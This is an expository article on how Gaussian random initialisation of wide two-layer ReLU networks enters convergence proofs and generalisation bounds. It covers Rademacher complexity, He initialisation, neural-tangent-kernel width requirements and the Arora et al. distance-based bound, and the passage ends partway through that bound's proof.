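# Random initialisation of wide ReLU networks and the role of the initial weight distribution in generalisation bounds

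## The network, its random starting weights and what a generalisation bound says

Random initialisation fills a neural network's weight matrices with random numbers before training. Some randomness is necessary because hidden neurons that start with identical weights receive identical updates and stay copies of one another. Usually, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends on the size of the layer. For a long time, initialisation was mainly a practical concern, because a good variance made training fast and a bad one made it stall. Since about 2017, it has also been used in proofs that a network with far more weights than training examples can still predict well on new data. These proofs establish a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse the trained network does on new data than on its training examples.

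### The model

Most of these proofs concern a network with a single hidden layer. The version here is the one that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It has m hidden neurons, takes an input x made of d numbers, and returns one number:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ReLU(w_r · x), with r running from 1 to m.

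ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(z, 0). Each input x has unit length, and its label lies between −1 and 1. The vector w_r holds the d weights that lead into neuron r, and the m vectors form the rows of a matrix W. The neuron's output weight, a_r, is either +1 or −1. Its gate is on for an input x when w_r · x is positive and off otherwise.

Before training, each w_r(0) is a draw from N(0, κ²I), which means that every entry is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation κ. Each a_r is a fair coin flip. Gradient descent then changes W and leaves the signs alone. It lowers the squared error ½ Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² over the n training examples, and at each step it adds to w_r the vector

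−η (a_r/√m) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i,

where η is the step size and the sum runs only over examples for which the gate of neuron r is on. An example whose gate is off has no effect on that neuron.

Fixing the output signs is a simplification, since practitioners train both layers. There is some evidence that the starting values matter mostly in the hidden layer. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 images and compared the size of the trained weights with their distance from the starting values. The two were nearly equal in the output layer, but the distance was much smaller than the size in wide hidden layers.

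### Training error, test error and Rademacher complexity

Suppose the examples are drawn independently from some distribution of pairs (x, y), and a loss scores each prediction. The training error L_S(f) is the average loss over the n training examples. The test error L_D(f) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is L_D(f) − L_S(f). For labels ±1, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) uses a convenient loss that equals 1 when the prediction has the wrong sign, 0 when y·f(x) exceeds 1, and 1 − y·f(x) in between. Because this loss is 1 on every misclassified example, an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the error rate. A bound above 1 is vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 1.

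For one function chosen in advance the gap is small, of order 1/√n, by ordinary averaging. The difficulty is that training chooses f on the basis of the examples, and among many candidates some will fit these particular examples by luck. Rademacher complexity measures how much room for luck a class F of functions leaves. Flip a fair coin ε_i = ±1 for each training input, find the function in F that agrees best with the flips, and average over all flips:

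R_S(F) = (1/n) E_ε [ sup over f in F of Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) ].

A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average to zero, while a class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs on the n inputs has complexity 1.

The standard theorem, in the form Arora and colleagues quote, takes a loss between 0 and c that changes by at most ρ times any change in the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every f in F satisfies

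L_D(f) ≤ L_S(f) + 2ρ R_S(F) + 3c √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The last term allows for an unlucky sample and is usually small. With c = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 13,007, it is about 0.036. The proof has two steps, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each inference. The first step in that version replaces the unknown distribution with a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Swapping an example with its imaginary counterpart leaves the probabilities unchanged, so random signs can be inserted into the sum, and separating the two samples again gives the factor 2. The second step shows that the largest gap stays close to its average, because changing any one example can shift it only by an amount of order 1/n.

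The theorem holds for all functions in F at once, so it applies to whichever one training produces. This requires that F not depend on the training examples. F may depend on W(0), which is independent of them, and all the bounds that use distance from the starting weights rely on this.

A ball of linear functions shows what a good answer looks like. Let F contain every x ↦ w · x with ‖w‖ ≤ B. For given signs, Σ_i ε_i w · x_i equals w · (Σ_i ε_i x_i), and the best w points along the vector in brackets, so the supremum is B‖Σ_i ε_i x_i‖. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. In the squared length every cross term ε_i ε_j x_i · x_j averages to zero, which leaves Σ_i ‖x_i‖² = n. Hence

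R_S(F) ≤ (B/n) √n = B/√n,

and the true value is never below this by more than a factor √2. The dimension d has dropped out. A linear predictor with a million weights and B = 10 has the same guarantee as one with a hundred weights and the same B. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds a caution about scale: doubling w doubles every output, so B means something only relative to the margin by which the predictor separates the classes.

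The centre of the ball does not affect the bound either. If F consists of the functions x ↦ (w_0 + u) · x for a fixed w_0 and all ‖u‖ ≤ B, the contribution of w_0 averages to zero over the signs and the bound is still B/√n, however long w_0 is. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018) applies this fact neuron by neuron to a network with random starting weights. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) applies it to a whole deep network by subtracting the function the untrained network computes and bounding only the change.

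### Why counting weights fails, and why the start matters

A network is over-parameterised when it has more weights than training examples. In one fairly extreme case, Lei and Xie trained networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s on 13,007 images of 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 1,024. The widest network had m = 2^18 = 262,144 hidden neurons, so its hidden layer alone had md ≈ 268 million weights, about 20,000 for each image.

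The oldest bounds for such networks count weights and are of order √(md/n). Here that is about 144, before constants and logarithms, while the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. At this d and n the formula drops below 1 only for networks of twelve neurons or fewer. Arora and colleagues point out that the VC dimension of these networks (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way) grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. In practice, large networks also fit random labels. The class of all networks of this width can therefore match almost any pattern of signs, so any bound that covers the whole class must be vacuous.

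Parameter counting also gives the wrong trend as width grows. Neyshabur and colleagues found that test error on CIFAR-10 kept falling as they widened the network, well past the width at which it fitted the training set perfectly, whereas a bound of order √(md/n) increases with width.

The solution is to use a smaller class that contains only networks training might reach. Gradient descent begins at W(0) and moves in small steps, so a natural candidate is the set of networks whose distance from initialisation, ‖W − W(0)‖_F, is at most some B, where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, defined the effective capacity of a network as the set of weights that training reaches with high probability over the draw of the data, for a given algorithm and random start. They then trained networks with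 four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many widths. The distance from initialisation stayed roughly constant or fell as the width grew, apart from a slight increase at very large widths. The distance was larger when they corrupted the labels.

If the network were linear in its weights near W(0), the calculation for a shifted ball would apply directly, with md as the dimension and no penalty for large md. A ReLU network is not linear in W, because gates flip as the weights move. The number of gates that flip depends on the distribution of the starting weights, and the proofs use the Gaussian distribution at this step.

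However, Nagarajan and Kolter could prove a width-independent complexity bound for this class only for networks without the ReLU. The distance from initialisation also grew with the sample size n, typically at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4. If B is this distance, the bound B/√n shrinks like n^−0.25 at the slower rate and n^−0.1 at the faster one. At the faster rate, ten times more data would cut the bound by only about a fifth.

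### How large the Gaussian start is

Fix an input x of length 1. The number w_r(0) · x is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance κ². ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square to κ²/2. The random signs a_r give the m terms mean zero and make them uncorrelated, so their variances add up to mκ²/2. The factor 1/√m divides this sum by m, so the untrained network's output has mean 0 and variance κ²/2 at every width. With κ = 1, a typical starting output is about 0.7, nearly as large as the labels. Arora and colleagues ran their experiments with κ = 0.01, which gives a typical starting output of about 0.007.

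The squared Frobenius norm ‖W(0)‖_F² is a sum of md independent squares, each with mean κ², so ‖W(0)‖_F is very close to κ√(md). The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix stretches a vector in a fixed direction by a factor of about κ√m. By a classical result on Gaussian matrices, the maximum over all directions in d-dimensional space is about κ(√m + √d). When m is much larger than d, the spectral norm is therefore smaller than the Frobenius norm by a factor close to √d.

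In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) chose κ for very deep networks by following the variance of the signal from layer to layer. A layer whose neurons each have k incoming weights multiplies the variance by ½ · k · Var(w), where the ½ is there because ReLU removes half of a symmetric signal. These factors compound over many layers, so they set this factor to 1 in each layer, which gives weights of variance 2/k. This is the fan-in form of He initialisation. The same argument for gradients travelling backwards gives the fan-out form, where the variance is 2 divided by the number of outgoing connections. They showed that either form is enough, since using one leaves only a harmless constant in the other direction. They also calculated that in a network with ten convolutional layers, the once common standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the gradient about 17,000-fold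 by the time it reaches the second layer. Their derivation was heuristic, and Nguyen (2021) supplied a rigorous one in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*.

For the hidden layer here, fan-in means κ² = 2/d and fan-out means κ² = 2/m. In deep networks with layers of similar width the two nearly coincide. In a wide two-layer network they are far apart. At d = 1,024 and m = 2^18:

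- with variance 2/d, ‖W(0)‖_F ≈ √(2m) ≈ 724 and the spectral norm is about 24;
- with variance 2/m, ‖W(0)‖_F ≈ √(2d) ≈ 45 and the spectral norm is about 1.5.

Arpit and Bengio (2019) prove in *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* that, with the fan-out form, the vector of hidden values has on average the same squared length as the input. The squared length is also reliably close to that average. By their inequality, the chance that it deviates by more than 10% at a width of 10,000 is less than 3 in 10,000. The fan-in form preserves size under a different assumption, that each of the d input coordinates is of order 1, so that the input has length about √d. With inputs scaled to length 1, as here, starting weights with variance 2/d give a small output, with standard deviation 1/√d ≈ 0.03.

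These norms show why distance from the origin is a poor measure of complexity. The untrained network is a single function independent of the data, so its generalisation gap is of order 1/√n at any width. Yet for Lei and Xie's widest network with fan-in weights, a bound of the form ‖W‖_F/√n is about 6.3 before training. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the corresponding result for deep networks, where the product of the layers' squared norms at initialisation grows as a power of the width but the gap does not grow.

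### Scaling conventions

Papers differ in where they put the dependence on width. The table takes output signs ±1 throughout and unit-length inputs.

| Convention | Factor before the sum | Variance of each hidden weight | Variance of the starting output | ‖W(0)‖_F | Spectral norm of W(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-width scaling | 1/√m | κ² | κ²/2 | κ√(md) | κ(√m + √d) |
| Mean-field scaling | 1/m | κ² | κ²/(2m) | κ√(md) | κ(√m + √d) |
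| He, fan-in | 1/√m | 2/d | 1/d | √(2m) | √(2m/d) + √2 |
| He, fan-out | 1/√m | 2/m | 1/m | √(2d) | √2 + √(2d/m) |

Networks in practice have no scaling factor in front of the sum. Their output weights are also random, with variance 2/m under the fan-in rule, so the 1/√m in the He rows stands in for output weights of about that size.

The scaling factor in front of the sum over the m neurons determines how far the weights must move to fit the labels. Suppose every neuron moves a distance s in a useful direction, so that the total distance ‖W − W(0)‖_F is s√m. With a factor of 1/√m, the output changes by order s√m, so s of order 1/√m is enough to fit a label of size 1, and the total distance stays of order 1 however wide the network is. Very wide networks have a fixed limiting kernel under this scaling. With a factor of 1/m, the output changes only by order s, so each neuron has to move a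 distance of order 1 and the total distance grows like √m.

Comparing hidden-layer norms across papers therefore requires accounting for the output layer too. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, multiplying all hidden weights by c and dividing all output weights by c changes neither the function nor the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms. In the example just given, the output layer has norm 1 under the 1/√m factor and 1/√m under the 1/m factor, so the product of output norm and distance travelled is of order 1 in both cases.

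The choice between the two He variances, 2/m and 2/d, changes the starting function itself. Lei and Xie remark that under He initialisation the part of their bound that comes from W(0) does not increase with m, which is correct for variance 2/m. For variance 2/d this term grows like √(m/d), and at their largest width it is 16 times as large as with variance 2/m.

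## How Gaussian starting weights keep ReLU gates stable, and the width this needs

A ball around W(0) is a useful class only if training ends inside a small one and few gates flip on the way. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved both for sufficiently wide networks in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. Using the previous section's network and squared error with κ = 1, they showed that gradient descent brings the training error to zero at a geometric rate. Their theorem allows any bounded labels, including random ones, so on its own it implies nothing about new data. However, later generalisation bounds reuse the proof's limits on how far each neuron moves and how many gates can flip.

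### An equation for the predictions

Let u_i(t) be the network's prediction on training input x_i at time t, and let the step size be so small that training is a continuous flow. By the chain rule, the predictions obey

du_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij(t) (y_j − u_j(t)),

where H_ij(t) equals x_i · x_j times the share of the m neurons whose gates are on for both x_i and x_j at time t. This is the neural tangent kernel of the network when only the hidden layer trains. The gradient of f(x_i) with respect to w_r is (a_r/√m) x_i if the gate is on and zero if it is off, and H_ij is the inner product of two such gradients, summed over neurons. The output signs drop out because a_r² = 1.

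The difference y − u is the residual. If the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above a positive number, every component of the residual shrinks at least as fast as the corresponding rate, whatever the labels are. The rest of the proof shows that this eigenvalue starts positive and stays positive.

### The kernel matrix at the start

At the start each neuron contributes an independent random term, so H(0) is an average of m independent matrices. Its expected value is

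H∞_ij = x_i · x_j (π − θ_ij) / (2π), where θ_ij = arccos(x_i · x_j)

is the angle between the two inputs. The formula comes from plane geometry. Only the component of w_r(0) in the plane through x_i and x_j affects the two gates, and under the Gaussian law this component points in a uniformly random direction. Each gate is on over a half-plane. Two half-planes tilted by θ overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ, which is a fraction (π − θ)/(2π) of a full turn.

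The distribution of H(0) does not depend on the initial scale κ, because multiplying w_r by a positive number leaves the sign of w_r · x, and therefore the gate, unchanged.

Each entry of H(0) is an average of m independent numbers, each equal to either 0 or x_i · x_j. Hoeffding's inequality implies that all n² entries are within √(log(2n²/δ)/(2m)) of their limits with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 inputs, δ = 0.05 and m = 262,144 (the widest network of Lei and Xie), this bound is about 0.006.

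The proof needs the smallest eigenvalue, though, and small errors in n² entries can add up. An eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by at most the spectral norm of the change, which is at most n times the largest change in any entry. The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is therefore at least ¾λ0 once

m ≥ 8n² log(2n²/δ) / λ0²,

where λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞.

Du and colleagues proved that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, where opposite directions also count as parallel. For any coefficients c_i, the quantity Σ_ij c_i c_j H∞_ij is the average over Gaussian w of the squared length of the vector

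Σ_i c_i x_i · [1 if w · x_i ≥ 0, else 0].

It can be zero only if this vector vanishes for almost every w. Some w with w · x_1 = 0 lies on none of the other inputs' dividing hyperplanes, because each of those meets the hyperplane of x_1 only in a lower-dimensional subspace. Moving this w slightly across the hyperplane of x_1 flips only the gate for x_1, so the vector changes by c_1 x_1. The vector is zero on both sides, so c_1 = 0. The same argument applies to every other input, so no non-trivial combination gives zero.

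This argument uses the jump in ReLU's gate and gives no lower bound on the size of λ0. For two unit inputs at angle θ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is ½ − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π), which is ½ for orthogonal inputs, about 0.018 at 0.1 radians, and close to θ/(2π) for smaller angles. Adding more inputs cannot raise it, so λ0 is at most the value for the closest pair in the dataset. Among n random points on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is at an angle of order 1/n, so λ0 falls at least that fast. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states more generally that the smallest kernel eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows. Any formula with λ0 in its denominator therefore also depends on n through λ0.

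### How many gates can switch

Suppose training moves the weights of neuron r by a distance of at most R. Since x has length 1, w_r · x changes by at most R, and the gate can switch only if |w_r(0) · x| ≤ R. Under the Gaussian start, w_r(0) · x has mean zero and standard deviation κ. Its density is highest at zero, where it equals 1/(κ√(2π)), and the interval from −R to R has length 2R. Hence

P(the gate can switch on x) ≤ √(2/π) · R/κ ≈ 0.8 R/κ.

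Probabilists call this an anti-concentration bound because it limits how much of the distribution can lie near one point. With R = 0.01 and κ = 1, at most about 0.8% of neurons can switch between active and inactive for a given input. With the same R and κ = 0.01, the interval extends one standard deviation either side of zero, and about 68% of neurons can switch, though the formula gives 80% because it treats the density as flat. The initial kernel is the same in both cases, but training can change it far more in the second.

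The trained weights depend on W(0), so we cannot treat them as a fixed shift of a random start. Du and colleagues count the neurons that could switch under any move of length at most R. Whether a neuron belongs to that group depends only on W(0), so the count holds for every weight matrix within R of W(0) at once, including the one that training reaches.

An entry H_ij can change by at most the share of neurons that can switch on x_i or on x_j, which averages at most 1.6 R/κ. Du and colleagues add this up over all n² entries, and then apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The total change is then at most 1.6 n²R/(κδ). The smallest eigenvalue was at least ¾λ0 at the start, and it stays above ½λ0 if this change is at most ¼λ0, which means

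R ≤ 0.157 κδλ0 / n².

This is the distance that each neuron may travel before the guarantee fails. It does not depend on the width.

### Closing the loop

As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) is at least λ0/2, the squared length of the residual satisfies

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖y − u(0)‖².

A neuron moves only as fast as the errors push it. Its speed is at most (1/√m) Σ_i |y_i − u_i(t)|, which is at most √(n/m) ‖y − u(t)‖. Since the residual decays exponentially, the total path is finite even if training runs for ever:

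‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (λ0√m).

Each starting prediction has mean 0 and variance κ²/2, so the expected value of ‖y − u(0)‖² is at most n(1 + κ²/2). By Markov's inequality again, ‖y − u(0)‖² exceeds n(1 + κ²/2)/δ with probability at most δ. For κ ≤ 1, each neuron therefore moves a distance of O(n/(λ0√(δm))). This distance shrinks as the network widens because the fit to the same labels is spread over more neurons.

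The reasoning so far is circular, because the proof of decay relies on a stable kernel, the proof of stability relies on short paths, and the paths are short because of the decay. Du and colleagues avoid this with a proof by contradiction. If some neuron reached distance R, there would be a first time this happened. Until then every neuron would be within R, so the kernel would be stable, the residual would decay, and no neuron could travel further than the bound just given. If the network is wide enough to make that bound smaller than R, this is a contradiction, so no neuron reaches R.

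Putting the two distances together gives the sufficient width. Keeping the constants from the steps above,

m > 163 (1/κ² + ½) · n⁶ / (λ0⁴ δ³),

which for κ ≤ 1 is of order n⁶/(λ0⁴κ²δ³). Du and colleagues state it for κ = 1, and Arora and colleagues note that other values cost an extra factor of 1/κ². Since the path length falls only as 1/√m, each factor in the argument enters the width squared:

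| Where it arises | Factor in √m | Factor in m |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the changes in all n² kernel entries | n² | n⁴ |
| Replacing the sum of n absolute errors by √n times the residual's length | √n | n |
| Length of the starting residual | √n | n |
| Room for the smallest eigenvalue to fall | 1/λ0 | 1/λ0² |
| Time the residual takes to decay | 1/λ0 | 1/λ0² |
| Markov's inequality for the gates | 1/δ | 1/δ² |
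| Markov's inequality for the starting residual | 1/√δ | 1/δ |
| Density of w_r(0) · x near zero | 1/κ | 1/κ² |

With a positive step size the proof is longer but similar. For each training input, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that cannot switch from those that can. The neurons that cannot switch change the prediction exactly as in the kernel equation, and the others add an error proportional to their number. With a step size η of order λ0/n², each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ0/2, so reaching a training error of ε takes on the order of (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps. They also show that, for the continuous flow, training both layers needs the same width up to a factor log(m/δ).

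### What the 1/κ² term means in practice

Lowering κ from 1 to 0.01 raises the sufficient width by a factor of about 6,700. A small κ is still useful because it makes the starting function small, and a later section covers the error that a large starting function leaves behind. This trade-off appears in Arora and colleagues' theorem, which predicts the training error at each step to within ε. The theorem requires κ of order εδ/√n and a width of order n⁷/(λ0⁴κ²δ⁴ε²), which becomes n⁸/(λ0⁴δ⁶ε⁴) at the largest permitted κ.

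Raising κ above 1 gains little. The gates become harder to flip, but the random starting outputs grow in proportion to κ, and the weights must move further to cancel them. This growth produces the ½ in the formula, so the required width never falls below a third of its value at κ = 1, however large κ is.

With the fan-in He variance, κ² = 2/d, the extra factor is about d/2, or 512 for inputs of dimension 1,024. With the fan-out He variance, κ² = 2/m, the condition cannot hold at any width. Neurons move a distance of order 1/√m, and w_r(0) · x is also of order 1/√m, so their ratio stays at about n/(λ0√δ) however wide the network is. The argument therefore cannot guarantee that few gates flip under fan-out weights with a 1/√m output factor, though it does not prove that many do.

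Du and colleagues tested the qualitative predictions on 1,000 random points from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random Gaussian labels and 100 steps of gradient descent. As predicted, wider networks fitted faster and ended with a smaller share of switched gates, and the neuron that moved furthest moved less. But the theorem can't explain these trends at widths anyone can train. For nearly orthogonal inputs, H∞ is close to ¼(I + G), where G is the matrix of inner products x_i · x_j, so λ0 is about ¼. With κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula above then requires about 5 × 10²⁶ neurons.

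### The lazy regime

Two lengths decide whether the gates hold. A typical value of |w_r(0) · x| is of order κ, and training changes it by at most n/(λ0√(δm)), up to a constant. When the second is much smaller than the first, almost every gate keeps its starting state, and the network computes approximately

f(x) ≈ (1/√m) Σ_r a_r w_r · x, with the sum over neurons whose gate was on for x at the start.

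The right-hand side is linear in W and is the linearisation of the network at W(0). Training is in the lazy regime when the weights move so little that the network behaves like this linearisation. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* traces the idea to Chizat and colleagues (2019).

In the linearised model the kernel is constant, so the training equation has an exact solution. The residual splits into components along the eigenvectors of H(0), and each decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the smallest eigenvalue as a worst-case training speed. Components with large eigenvalues decay fastest, so labels that lie mostly along those eigenvectors are quick to fit.

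In lazy training, some neurons can still switch. The share that can switch on a given input falls like 1/√m, so their number can grow like √m. The total distance the weights move also need not vanish as m grows. It is at most √m times the largest distance any single neuron moves, so it is at most of order n/(λ0√δ) at every width. A sharper estimate of this total distance gives the width-free generalisation bound of the next section.

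Whether training is lazy depends on the scaling convention as well as the width. Under mean-field scaling, each neuron moves a distance of order 1, so when κ is also of order 1, widening the network does not freeze the gates.

### Which powers are artefacts

The n⁶ is due in large part to the choice of inequalities. Du and colleagues wrote that they had used only the simplest ones to keep the proof clean, and that better tools should reduce the width. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced it to n⁴/λ0⁴ within the same framework, with a factor log³(n/δ) in place of the powers of 1/δ.

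The saving in width comes from the first row of the table. Du and colleagues bound the spectral norm of the kernel's change by the sum of its absolute entries. If all n² entries change by about s, that sum is n²s, while the Frobenius norm, which also bounds the spectral norm from above, is only ns. Using the Frobenius norm therefore reduces √m by a factor of n and m by a factor of n². This requires every entry to change by about the average amount, not just a small total. The condition holds here because the share of neurons whose gates can flip on a given input is an average of m independent zeros and ones, which rarely strays far from its mean. Bernstein's inequality makes this precise with an exponentially small failure probability, so δ now enters only through a logarithm. The union bound over all pairs of inputs adds only a factor of log n inside the bound. Most of the excess width comes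 from summing absolute values and using Markov's inequality.

The remaining n⁴ depends on the data. The Frobenius norm of a matrix equals its spectral norm only when the matrix has rank one, and the factor √n in the speed of a neuron is needed only if the errors all push the weights the same way. Song and Yang express this through two numbers. One, α, limits how far the kernel matrix of a single random neuron can deviate from H∞, and it is at most n. The other, θ, is the smallest number for which every |x_i · x_j| with i ≠ j is at most θ/√n (here θ isn't an angle), and it is at most √n. Their sufficient width is

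n² α(α + θ²) / λ0⁴, up to logarithms,

which is n²/λ0⁴ when α and θ stay bounded and returns to n⁴/λ0⁴ in the worst case. Nearly orthogonal inputs are the favourable case. Images with non-negative pixels are not: their inner products do not shrink as n grows, so α and θ² both grow like n and the gain disappears.

Generalisation needs more width than fitting does. Song and Yang also worked out how the width condition in Arora and colleagues' generalisation theorem depends on n, and found n¹⁴/κ², times powers of 1/λ0 and logarithmic factors.

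The power of 1/λ0 is partly an artefact too, at least for smooth activations. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026), which concerns networks trained to satisfy differential equations, controls the matrix of gradients directly instead of the kernel, which is that matrix times its own transpose. This saves a factor of 1/λ0 in the width, but it requires gradients that change in proportion to the movement of the weights. A ReLU gradient jumps when a gate flips, so the squared change in the gradient matrix is proportional to R, not R². The same calculation for ReLU therefore gives n⁴/λ0⁴ again, which removes the surplus n² without Bernstein's inequality but does not improve the power of 1/λ0.

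### Later reductions for the square loss

Several groups worked on the exponent of n in the width requirement at about the same time. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019) lists n⁴ for Zhang and colleagues and n⁶ for Du and colleagues. Early requirements for deep networks were much larger, with powers as high as n²⁴. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) lowered them with a better lower bound on the gradient and a sharper estimate of the length of the training path, which improve the decay time and the distance travelled in the table above.

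Changing the starting distribution can also reduce the width needed. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) starts the neurons in pairs with identical Gaussian weights, which reduces the width for ReLU networks on arbitrary inputs from about n⁴ to about n². The formulas above suggest why pairing helps. If the two neurons in a pair have opposite output signs, their contributions cancel and the starting function is exactly zero. Training then has no random initial output to correct, so the ½ in 1/κ² + ½ disappears and increasing κ makes the gates more stable without a drawback. For large enough κ the gate condition drops out, leaving only the width needed to keep H(0) close to H∞, which is of order n² log(n/δ)/λ0².

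Stable gates are not necessary for fitting the data. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, considers deep ReLU networks with every layer trained, and tracks only the output of the last hidden layer. That output changes continuously with the weights, because ReLU is continuous even though its gate is not, so the proof can ignore gate switches. It needs one wide layer, whose width is linear, quadratic or cubic in n depending on the initialisation, whereas earlier proofs needed every hidden layer to have width of at least order n⁸. Song and Yang had listed linear width for ReLU networks as an open problem two years earlier. But because Nguyen's proof does not track gates, it does not provide the control over them that generalisation arguments built on a linearised network need.

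The most recent results go beyond the lazy regime, but not for ReLU. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study networks with bounded, smooth activations such as tanh. They add Gaussian noise to the gradient flow, along with a weight penalty chosen to match the Gaussian starting distribution. The long-run distribution of the weights is then the starting distribution reweighted by e^(−βL), where L is the training loss and 1/β the noise level. As a result, if a badly conditioned kernel is very unlikely under the Gaussian start, it remains unlikely at any later time in training, even though the weights may have moved far from W(0).

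Their sufficient width is about βn. Under the standard parameterisation, a useful guarantee needs β of order n for one hidden layer and n² for deep networks, which gives widths of n² and n³. They report that existing proofs without noise need only n^(5/3) and n². The guarantee is also weaker because constant noise keeps the training loss from reaching zero, leaving it at order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deep networks. In the shallow case the exact condition is on md, the product of width and input dimension, so high-dimensional inputs reduce the required width. In their experiments on a shallow network, noisy training turned the gradient matrix well away from its starting direction, while the smallest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix stayed clear of zero. This is evidence that the kernel can stay well conditioned outside the lazy regime.

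| Source | Network | Sufficient width, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer, κ = 1 | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) |
| Song and Yang | The same | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| Song and Yang | The same, nearly orthogonal inputs | n²/λ0⁴ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer, paired starting weights | n² |
| Nguyen | Deep ReLU, one wide layer | n, n² or n³, depending on the start |
| Tsipory and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth activation, noisy training | n² |

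Lei and Xie's widest network has about 20 neurons per image. A requirement of n² neurons would mean about 170 million, roughly 650 times as many, before counting constants or powers of 1/λ0. For the square loss, proofs that rely on stable ReLU gates still require more neurons than this network has. The logistic loss allows far narrower networks when a margin separates the classes, as a later section explains.

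## A width-free bound from the distance the weights travel

The previous section's limit on the total distance the weights travel, of order n/(λ0√δ), is too loose for a generalisation bound. Using it as the radius of a ball around W(0) gives a bound that grows like √n, so more data would weaken the guarantee. The radius is this large because it has to hold for every labelling of the inputs, including random ones. Arora and colleagues replaced it with an estimate that uses the actual labels.

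### The theorem

Let y be the vector of the n training labels. After enough steps of gradient descent, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the starting weights,

L_D(f) ≤ √( 2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n ) + O( √( log(n/(λ0δ)) / n ) ).

The loss can be any function that lies between 0 and 1, equals 0 when the prediction matches the label, and changes by no more than the prediction does. For labels ±1, the loss in the first section that equals 1 on every misclassified example meets these conditions, so the formula also bounds the error rate.

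Neither m nor κ appears in the formula, and the leading term depends only on the training inputs and labels, so it can be computed before any training. The width and the initial scale appear in the conditions instead:

- κ is at most of order λ0δ/n.
- m is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/3, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ on n fresh inputs is at least λ0.
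- Training lasts at least on the order of log(n/δ)/(ηλ0) steps.

The proof first estimates how far the weights travel, and then bounds the complexity of the ball they end up in.

### The distance

Let Z be the matrix whose n columns are the gradients of the n predictions, with one row for each of the md hidden weights. Then H = ZᵀZ, and a gradient step changes the weights by −ηZ(u − y), where u is the vector of predictions.

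Suppose first that the starting outputs are zero and no gate ever flips, so that Z keeps its starting value Z(0). Each step multiplies the residual by I − ηH(0), and the sum of all the steps is a geometric series:

total movement = Σ_k η Z(0)(I − ηH(0))^k y = Z(0)H(0)⁻¹y.

The movement Z(0)H(0)⁻¹y has squared length yᵀH(0)⁻¹Z(0)ᵀZ(0)H(0)⁻¹y = yᵀH(0)⁻¹y. No shorter movement fits the labels in the linearised network, because any other movement that fits them differs from this one by a vector orthogonal to every column of Z(0), and adding that vector increases the length.

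In a real run the starting outputs are not zero, some gates flip, and H(0) differs slightly from H∞. Arora and colleagues bound the effect of all three:

‖W(k) − W(0)‖_F ≤ √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) + O( nκ/(λ0δ) ) + poly(n, 1/λ0, 1/δ) / (m^{1/4} κ^{1/2}).

The error nκ/(λ0δ) comes from the starting outputs, which the weights must cancel as well as fit the labels.

The last error comes mostly from flipped gates. The share of gates that can flip is proportional to 1/(κ√m). The squared change in Z is proportional to this share, so the change in Z is proportional to its square root, 1/(m^{1/4}κ^{1/2}).

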